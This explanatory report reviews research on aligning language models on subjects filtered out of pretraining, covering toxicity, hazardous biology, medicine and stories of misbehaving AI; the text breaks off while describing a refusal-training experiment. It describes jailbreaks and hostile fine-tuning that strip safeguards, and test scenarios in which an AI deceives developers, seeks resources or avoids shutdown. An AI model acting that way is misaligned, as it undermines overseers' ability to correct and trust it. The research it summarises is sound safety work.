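# Can a language model be aligned on a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data?

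## What is the question, and why is the answer in doubt?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. Nearly everything it can later do with chemistry, French or contract law comes from this stage. But a freshly pretrained model only continues text, and has no settled habit of answering questions or of declining some of them. Developers teach it those habits in the second stage, post-training, which covers all the later training that shapes behaviour. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants.

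Some of what a model learns in pretraining is dangerous if misused. For example, the knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to make biological weapons (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). A developer can leave such a subject out of the pretraining corpus so that the model never learns it, or let the model learn it and then train the model's behaviour. The second approach typically uses refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline one class of requests while answering others. Some developers already combine data filtering with safety post-training, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

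It is less clear whether post-training still works on a subject that pretraining left out. A model that has never read about a subject might not recognize questions about it, or might not understand why some of them are harmless and others are not. Papers often call the missing subject the "forget" domain, but the model never learned it, so this report uses "removed domain" instead. Everything else is the "retained domain". A "filtered model" is pretrained without the removed domain, and the "unfiltered baseline" is the same model pretrained on all the data.

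### Three ways to leave a subject out

The usual method is document filtering, which drops every document that a classifier or a word list flags. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used a classifier to score each document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It discarded every document that scored above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the subject but also removes more harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) started from a list of terms typical of hazardous biology. Its strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

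The trouble with whole documents is that they are rarely about one thing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, acquired some basic French from French phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering comes in two forms, and an invented sentence from a travel guide shows how they differ from document filtering:

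> The ferry leaves at noon; take an antihistamine for seasickness and bring a coat.

Suppose that the removed domain is medicine and that the token classifier flags the phrase "take an antihistamine for seasickness". (Rathi and Radford wanted to catch whole phrases, since flagging the technical word alone would leave most of the advice in place.)

| Method | What the model reads | What the model learns to predict |
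|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, if the classifier flags the page | Nothing; the whole page is gone | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The full sentence | "The ferry leaves at noon;" and "and bring a coat." |
| Token removal | "The ferry leaves at noon; ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ and bring a coat." | "The ferry leaves at noon;" and "and bring a coat." |

Document filtering removes either too much here or too little. If the classifier flags the page, the model also loses what it says about the ferry and the coat. If the classifier passes the page, which seems more likely for a travel guide, the model learns all the seasickness advice.

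During pretraining, the software measures how badly the model predicted each token (the loss) and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens' loss out of this adjustment. The model still processes those tokens as context when it predicts later text such as "and bring a coat", however, and Rathi and Radford note that it may form a non-trivial internal representation of them that way. Token removal prevents this by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

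These differences matter for post-training because they affect how much exposure a filtered model has already had to the subject. Loss masking leaves medical words in the model's input throughout pretraining, while token removal leaves only the ones that the classifier missed.

### What "aligned" would mean here

To align a model is to make it behave as its developers intend, and on a removed domain that could mean quite a lot or very little. It helps to set out the possible demands as a ladder:

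1. Recognise the subject. Something in the model's internal processing has to separate a question about influenza from a question about ferries.
2. Decline requests about the subject, while still answering requests about everything else. A model that turns away the ferry question too is guilty of over-refusal.
3. Tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the subject, for example a question about how to make influenza spread more easily from a question about how long the illness lasts.
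4. Answer the harmless requests well.

To recognise a subject and decline requests about it, a model only has to tell that subject apart from others, which in principle it could do without understanding it. Sorting harmful requests from harmless ones requires distinctions within the subject, where the filtered model has read least. Answering well seems to conflict directly with filtering, since a good answer about influenza needs facts about influenza that the developer deliberately removed (unless someone supplies them in the prompt). A result on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the harder ones, and a claim that the model can still be aligned may mean only that it has learned to refuse.

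### Wu's argument for teaching the subject

Jeff Wu set out the case against filtering in a short blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), using racism as his example. If a developer removes racist documents from the corpus, a user can still ask the model for an essay defending an openly racist thesis. How well the model writes it will depend on how far it can generalise from other essays and from statements that resemble the thesis. Wu's alternative is to keep the racist text and use pretraining for "learning knowledge" and later fine-tuning for "learning behavior". The fine-tuning might train the model to argue against the thesis whenever a user asks for such an essay.

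He grants that this is more work. Somebody has to produce good fine-tuning data, probably with people involved, and decide what the model should do in contested cases, whereas a developer who filters can simply be conservative. But he thinks filtering is easier because it avoids questions the developer has to face anyway, such as which behaviours it wants and what to do if the pretraining text hardly contains them or people disagree about them. The post is remembered for a comparison, which Wu himself calls very imperfect, to raising an anti-racist child. He argues for teaching the child about racism and then how to combat it, rather than sheltering the child from it.

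Wu offers only the analogy to explain why a sheltered model would be hard to train. Rathi and Radford give a testable version of the worry, which is that a model might need to know the undesired material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. The reasoning seems to be that fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mostly selects among things the model can already do, so there is little to select from when the model has no notion of a subject.

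Wu also expects filtering to work less well and fine-tuning to work better as models improve. A model that generalises well will infer the intent behind the racist essay even if it saw no examples of such intent in pretraining, and it will need fewer examples to learn the values its developers are trying to teach.

The problems raised by the forecast and the analogy cannot both apply at full strength to the same model and subject. If a model can work out what racism is from everything else it has read, the filter has leaked, but the model also has some grasp of the subject for fine-tuning to build on. Fine-tuning would have nothing to build on only if the filter had not leaked.

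Some evidence supports the mechanism behind the forecast. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that gave only the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards the models could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no single training example contained that information. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which is the direction Wu predicted. However, the ability was unreliable, and the models had thousands of statements about each city and only had to connect them to something they already knew from pretraining. Rebuilding a whole science from hints would be much harder.

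Direct measurements of filtering at different model sizes have so far been evidence against Wu's view. Roland and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). The gap on the removed domain widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both studies measured how well a model predicts text from the removed domain, whereas Wu is concerned with what a model does when a user asks for something. Even the largest of these models, at 5 billion parameters, is small, and Rathi and Radford allow that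 the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from the few samples that slip through a filter.

Wu offered intuitions and ran no experiment. He wrote that he had no strong opinion on what developers should do at the time, agreed that pretraining data clearly needed improvement, and disclosed that fine-tuning was part of his job. His choice of racism as an example may matter more than these caveats. Racism is an attitude that people can express in ordinary words, while virology is largely a body of facts and methods, so an argument about racism may not apply to virology. Later experiments roughly fit this distinction. Models that had seen less toxic text were harder to align on toxic requests, while some of Rathi and Radford's models readily learned to refuse medical questions despite never having learned medicine.

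### The case for never teaching it

The argument on the other side starts from the observation that post-training tends to be shallow. Researchers often describe safety fine-tuning as a wrapper, a thin layer of behaviour over capabilities that remain in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, repeats this description, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) raises much the same worry about safety training that comes only after pretraining. A user can get round the wrapper with the right wording in a prompt (a jailbreak), and someone with a copy of the model's weights can remove it by fine-tuning.

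Researchers have tried to delete knowledge from models after training, which is called unlearning. Results have been poor, and the supposedly deleted knowledge often comes back after a little fine-tuning. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), about an image generator, justified aggressive filtering on the grounds that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder.

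If a model lacks knowledge of a subject, an attacker who gets past its refusals gains little. A blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the study *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb and is therefore unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. To restore the capability, the attacker has to teach the model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models of 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered baseline after 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. The study also tested circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of text from a chosen domain. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia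 text, unrelated to biological weapons, was enough to undo circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed domain.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms, and they suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training material. Filtering can also have a much smaller effect than it did in their study. When Chen and colleagues filtered out weapons-related text, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%.

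The explanation is now in dispute too. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the *Deep Ignorance* models' weights without changing their output. The filtered model then fitted the attacker's training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, which suggests that part of its resistance came from how its weights happened to be arranged and had little to do with missing information. However, the attacks ran for only 293 steps, and the rescaled filtered model still scored somewhat lower than the unfiltered one on questions held back from training (54% against 60%). The results therefore cast doubt on the size of the filtered model's advantage but don't show that it has none.

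### Users will ask anyway

Even if a filter works perfectly, developers must still decide how the model should respond when someone raises the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions before any refusal training. Some answers repeated themselves and others were irrelevant. The worrying ones were fluent but false, such as the reply that began "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer". Such a model is useless to a would-be poisoner, but a plain refusal would be better for a worried parent, who may not be able to tell that the model's answer is worthless.

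Filters can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. When OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator, the model began to produce almost exclusively pictures of men for the prompt "a ceo". One likely reason was that the filter had discarded more images of women. OpenAI reweighted the remaining data to correct this.

Filtering also doesn't keep the subject out completely. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so some medical text got through. More importantly, a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models made good use of a relevant passage when the prompt contained one. Once the model has the information, only its trained behaviour or an outside monitor can stop it from giving the user the answer.

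One objection to filtering is that post-training good enough to control a model that can look everything up would presumably also control a model that had learned everything in pretraining, so the filter would be unnecessary. The usual reply is that nobody has post-training that good, so it is worth having a second barrier that fails for different reasons. Rathi and Radford accordingly advise against making filtering the only safeguard. But this reply works only if the barriers don't interfere with each other. If Wu's analogy holds for subjects like biology, filtering weakens the post-training that has to control the model once someone bypasses the filter.

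## Does removing toxic text or depictions of bad behaviour make later alignment harder?

Developers were filtering toxic text (profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit writing) out of pretraining corpora well before researchers experimented with filtering out hazardous biology. The original version of C4, a widely used 2019 corpus of web pages, excluded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The main evidence that filtering can make later alignment harder also comes from research on toxic text.

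### Writing toxic text and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with different toxicity thresholds. They used an automatic scorer, the Perspective API, to rate each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and dropped every document above the threshold. The strictest threshold left 61% of the data. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which drops the least toxic documents.

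Longpre and colleagues found that the most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. On every identification dataset, the best model was one trained on data from the inverse filter. They tested each model after fine-tuning it on labelled examples of the identification task, so the fine-tuning had not made up for what the filter removed. This result roughly fits Jeff Wu's analogy of the sheltered child.

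Differences in text quality may explain part of these results, though. The more toxic documents were longer and scored higher on an automatic measure of writing quality (books contain a good deal of strong language). A strict filter therefore removes a lot of good prose along with the abuse, and question answering on unrelated subjects got 2.7% worse under the strictest one. The inverse filter removed only 8% of the data and improved question answering by 1.7%, so the model trained on the remaining text may be better at identifying toxicity partly because that text was better in general. The effects can also be modest. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from a second corpus, toxicity identification scores fell by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%.

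A model that is slightly worse at identifying toxicity is not necessarily harder to detoxify. Testing this required varying the toxic text in pretraining and then trying to detoxify the resulting models.

### Why a rare feature might be hard to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen a model's knowledge of toxicity during pretraining. Citing evidence that post-training is shallow, they reasoned that if it can't eliminate this knowledge, strengthening the knowledge first might be better, because post-training would then have a clearer target.

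The argument depends on how a network stores concepts. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and many concepts (or "features") seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A network usually has more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another and some have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

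> E(i) = the maximum, over all other features j, of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 when some other feature lies along the same line. The formula takes the absolute value because features that point in opposite directions are also entangled. Moving towards one means moving away from the other.

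Entanglement makes it harder to edit one concept in a model without affecting others. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for sport. If a developer moves the activations one unit away from toxicity, the activations also move 0.8 units away from sport, and the model will probably write less well about sport. At a cosine of 0.1, the side effect would be slight.

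Li and colleagues then tested whether the amount of training data affects entanglement. They trained tiny networks with four-dimensional activations on sequences of symbols from three random processes. Each process had four characteristic sequences, so the networks had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. The largest overlap between twelve directions in four dimensions is always at least √((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)), or about 0.43. They cut the data from one process by varying amounts and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that process was rare, its sequences were much more entangled than the others. With more data from that process, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the others' average of around 0.8.

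A plausible reason is that an overlap causes errors whenever either of the two features appears. These errors are more frequent when both features are common than when one is rare, so training gives common features more room. Li and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on clean text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated, more common concepts. Strongly suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

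The toy experiment's twelve sequences of four symbols are far simpler than toxicity, which is probably many features rather than one. The experiment makes the hypothesis reasonable, but the case for it depends on results from actual language models.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they used as a source of almost entirely toxic text. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the proportion of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step. The models trained without 4chan posts stand in for filtered models, since the researchers added toxic text rather than filtering it out. The other models were therefore trained on more text in total.

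The extra 4chan text had little effect on general ability. When Li and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these models are weak.

To test whether the models represented toxicity differently, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens). Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a sentence is toxic. The sentences came from Toxigen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about various groups. In the model with 25% 4chan, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than in the clean model, but more heads had very accurate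 probes. This matters because the steering method below acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes. Probe accuracy measures how well a model separates toxic from harmless text, which isn't the same as entanglement, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled in the language models is an inference from the probes and from how the models responded to treatment.

Li and colleagues tried several treatments. They prompted the models to be respectful. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text, and applied it to 30 attention heads at different strengths. They used two ordinary kinds of post-training as well. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less so. They then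 used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 Toxigen prompts from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, and lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
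| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss increased much less.

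The DPO row is probably the most important for the question of alignment, because DPO is a standard post-training method and Li and colleagues used a general-purpose set of preferences. DPO lowered the 4chan model's toxicity by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3. The 4chan model's higher starting toxicity doesn't easily explain this difference, since it also ended up 11 points lower than the clean model.

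After supervised fine-tuning, the final difference is only 1.7 points. Li and colleagues give no error bars and used two pretrained models per mixture, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their fine-tuning data consisted mostly of general instructions and answers, so the result provides little evidence about fine-tuning aimed at toxicity. But refusal training is often supervised fine-tuning, and it would be a mistake to assume that the large effects of steering apply to it.

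Above 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Under DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and was back up to 29.3 at 20%. Entanglement can't easily explain this, because more examples of toxicity should only make its direction clearer. Presumably the model's growing tendency to write toxic text eventually outweighs the greater ease of suppressing it. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for models and corpora of this size and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

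Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing each next token from about 25 equally likely candidates instead of 14. The same setting raised the clean model's loss less than half as much. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, since steering against a less entangled feature should raise the loss less. The result is still compatible with the hypothesis because the 4chan model needs much weaker steering to reach a given level of toxicity. This advantage was smaller on a second dataset, Real Toxicity Prompts, where weak steering gave the 4chan model a toxicity of 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed medium steering to reach 20.4, at a loss of 2.72.

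Li and colleagues also attacked the models with a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. They present the 38.5% as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack, but the gap between the two models is 7.5 percentage points (15 requests) with a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

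Apart from this last test, "aligned" in these experiments means that the model continues a text without being offensive. Nobody taught the models to decline requests.

### Keeping only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues did teach their models to refuse harmful requests. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 for a wide range of harms, including harassment, fraud and malware, and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They then gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests (the attack success rate).

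Right after post-training, the ordinary model and the models with safety pretraining all had low rates. Maini and colleagues describe these rates as near zero, but they also report that the ordinary model's rate later nearly quadrupled. If it ended at the 38.8% below, it must have started closer to 10%. The differences emerged when the researchers fine-tuned the models further, on harmless school mathematics problems. This sort of fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals unintentionally.

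| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those pages | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model five points worse than not filtering. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns "fails to learn how to respond to them", which is nearly the same argument as Wu's. But they made this comparison after the mathematics training, so it bears on how well the refusals lasted and does not show that the filtered model was harder to teach in the beginning. The filter was also very broad. It removed every page with any sign of harm, across many subjects, and Maini and colleagues warn that such a corpus may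 lose a good deal of factual coverage.

The rewritten pages produced the largest single improvement in the table, lowering the rate by ten points from the filtered model's. In one example, a web page offering a picture postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The model still learns that such things happened, but also why they were wrong. This is the study's best support for the idea that exposure helps, although we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the subject matter and how much from the commentary. The refusals and moral lessons are weaker evidence because they amount to alignment training during pretraining, and might help a model regardless of what else was in its training data.

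Some of the same researchers studied timing in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models of the same size, keeping one on safe text throughout and switching the others from safe text to a mixture with rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. In tests straight after pretraining, with the usual sampling method, the model that never switched was the least safe and those that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest. Models that switched earlier also answered more harmless requests, so the added refusals improved safety without increasing over-refusal.

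Sam and colleagues did not include a model pretrained on unfiltered text, so their experiment does not confirm that filtering backfires. It shows that safe text alone does worse than safe text followed by deliberate safety lessons, which is much less surprising than safe text doing worse than the raw web. The evidence that safe text does worse than the raw web is still the five points in Maini and colleagues.

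### A second look at the same models

These results seem to contradict the biology experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering held up well against hostile fine-tuning. The same researchers attacked two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and harmful text and one whose data had not. One attack fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Another was few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains several examples of compliance before the actual request. They tested the models on 250 requests not used in the attacks.

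On average, the filtered model withstood the fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, whereas in biology filtering had held off fine-tuning for a long time. The filtered model was also substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Its small lead under hostile fine-tuning contrasts with the five-point deficit that Maini and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning. The two tests used different training data, requests and grading, so neither result refutes the other, but together they suggest that the harm from filtering depends a good deal on how one measures it. Circuit breaking was effective in the same experiments, so post-training could still work on these models despite the lack of harmful text in their pretraining data.

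From this, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, a contrast much like that between virology and racism. Knowledge, in their sense, comes from a small share of the training documents. A propensity, such as being offensive or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge. They suspect that filtering can durably suppress knowledge, and that the idea that bad data leads to good models applies only to propensities.

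They offer this as speculation, and their comparison leaves room for doubt because the subject was not the only thing that changed. The biology models had no instruction tuning and were tested mainly on whether they could answer multiple-choice questions. The models in the re-test were a quarter of the size, had been trained as assistants, and were tested on whether they would comply. More importantly, the biology result shows that a filtered model stays ignorant, but the multiple-choice tests did not measure whether it would learn to refuse questions about biology.

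### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems, from research papers on deception to stories about science-fiction villains such as HAL 9000. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. They used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the data in the main stage of pretraining, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained with and without the filter.

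The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action always offers the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Before post-training, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the filtered model, trained without the bad examples, picked it 31% of the time. On a separate set of scenarios based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

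Tice and colleagues next gave both models identical post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. This narrowed the gap, but the filtered model was still ahead by 4 to 10 percentage points on the main scenarios and by 5 to 13 points on the textbook ones, depending on the instructions that preceded each scenario. The only models for which filtering made almost no difference were another pair, whose pretraining text included about 1% invented documents in which AI systems face hard choices and behave well. The table gives rates for the main scenarios. The figures after post-training are for the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the closest to the wording used before post-training.

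| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 12% |
| Filtered, with added stories of aligned AI | 4% | 11% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 27% |

Under the other instructions, the two models trained on stories of aligned AI differed by only two or three points, and neither was consistently better. Adding good examples evidently did much more than removing bad ones, and once the good examples were included, also removing the bad ones made little difference.

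The last row looks like the 4chan result. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining was the worst of the five before post-training, but afterwards it did better than both the plain unfiltered model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the mechanism may be the one Li and colleagues describe, in which more examples of a behaviour make it easier to target. But the effect is fragile. When they added the same kind of stories only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 47% of the time after post-training, which is worse than with no added stories. Also, the misalignment rate of the model in the table started to fall late in pretraining, while it was still being trained on those stories. They have no clear explanation for this early fall, and it means post-training can't account for all of the improvement.

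One result in the table hints that filtering made the model harder to improve. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by four percentage points but did not lower the filtered model's. This is weak evidence, though, because the filtered model's rate did fall to 28% with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, while the unfiltered model's fell to 34%.

The post-training was also poorly matched to the test. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for dangerous or offensive material, and hardly any were about an AI deceiving its developers or seeking power. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch probably explains why some of their models got slightly worse during post-training. It also means that nobody has yet tried hard to align the filtered model on deception and power-seeking.

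The size of the original gap is also a little uncertain. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose whichever action came first. Tice and colleagues presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect this tendency rather than a leaning towards misaligned actions.

Even so, the result doesn't fit neatly into the division between knowledge and propensities. Choosing to deceive one's developers is a propensity, but the filter reduced it, and the filtered model still behaved better after post-training, though by a smaller margin. With toxicity, the filtered model also started out better behaved, but it was more toxic than the unfiltered model after DPO and steering. The difference in subject may explain the different outcomes, or the post-training in *Alignment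 Pretraining* may have barely addressed the behaviour that the scenarios measured.

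## Can a model that never learned medicine be taught to refuse medical questions?

In a short part of the study that introduced token filtering, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models and then taught them to refuse medical questions. None of the experiments on toxic text or misbehaving AI removed a body of knowledge and then taught a model to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford conclude that models pretrained with token filtering "can still be aligned on the forget domain", and in the experiment's heading they make the stronger claim that token filtering makes alignment easier.

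### Taking medicine out of the corpus

Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly for practical reasons. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are so hard that small models would fail them with or without a filter. A model with one or two billion parameters can learn enough medicine to make the effect of filtering measurable.

They based their definition of medicine on the exams they planned to use as tests. It includes symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology. It leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare, as well as genetics and biochemistry with no medical purpose. The filtered models were therefore still trained on a good deal of text about health in the everyday sense.

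Another language model can label whole documents, but token filtering needs a label for every word piece, and Rathi and Radford had no ready source of those. They derived the labels from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They had one Claude model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones, which left 600 after they discarded those with unreliable descriptions. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features had activations four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens were added, so that the labels covered whole phrases.

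Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two models of 224 million parameters, one reading each text forwards and the other backwards. The word "virus" shows why they wanted both, since the clue that separates virology from computer security may come before the word or after it. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that really are medical with the share of medical tokens that get flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

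For document filtering, they trained another classifier on top of the same pair of models, using Claude's labels for whole documents. It scored 0.941, higher than the token classifier scored on its own task. But only about half of the tokens in the 18% of documents it flagged were medical. Of all documents, 37% were more than a tenth medical, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and still passed the filter.

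Rathi and Radford then pretrained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, in four ways: with no filter, with document filtering, with loss masking and with token removal. They used their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, for the refusal experiment.

### Was the medicine gone?

Rathi and Radford tested whether the filtered models had learned medicine anyway, in which case teaching them to refuse medical questions would provide little evidence about removed domains. The filtered models scored near chance on two collections of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Lack of exam technique doesn't explain this, because all the models had first practised on 122,000 examples, most of them multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models also scored around chance without the practice, when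 Rathi and Radford checked which of the possible answers each model gave the highest probability.

The filters left the models' scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects largely unchanged, although token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later reimplemented document filtering and token removal for medicine on the same corpus, in models of up to about a billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions (higher is worse). The table shows how much each filter raised this loss in their largest models, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

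| Test questions | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Biology | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| General knowledge | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Both filters hurt performance most on medicine, and token removal hurt it more than twice as much as document filtering did. This matches the pattern Rathi and Radford found.

However, a model can look ignorant of a skill and still have most of it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a chess model on game records but never trained it to predict the reply to a check. As with loss masking, the replies stayed in the text the model read. When in check, the model put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check. But when there was more than one legal reply, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move actually played 64% of the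 time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

The medical models are less likely to have hidden knowledge of this kind. Rathi and Radford's second version of the exams required the models to rank the possible answers, and the filtered models still scored around chance. The difference in subject probably explains the difference in outcome. Much of the skill of answering a check follows from how the pieces move, which the chess model had learned from the rest of the game. A model can't work out the treatment for a blood clot from general web pages in the same way.

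### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford first turned each pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on 460,000 example conversations. All four then answered general requests about equally well, though filtering made the answers slightly worse.

They then fine-tuned these assistants on two datasets at once. The first was HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions such as "How do adults usually get botulism?" and "Can lung cancer be cured?". They paired each question with a one-sentence refusal as the training answer. The second was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and questions, which they paired with ordinary helpful answers. The goal was a model that would refuse health questions and still answer everything else.

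To test this, Rathi and Radford asked each model held-out questions from the same two collections and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

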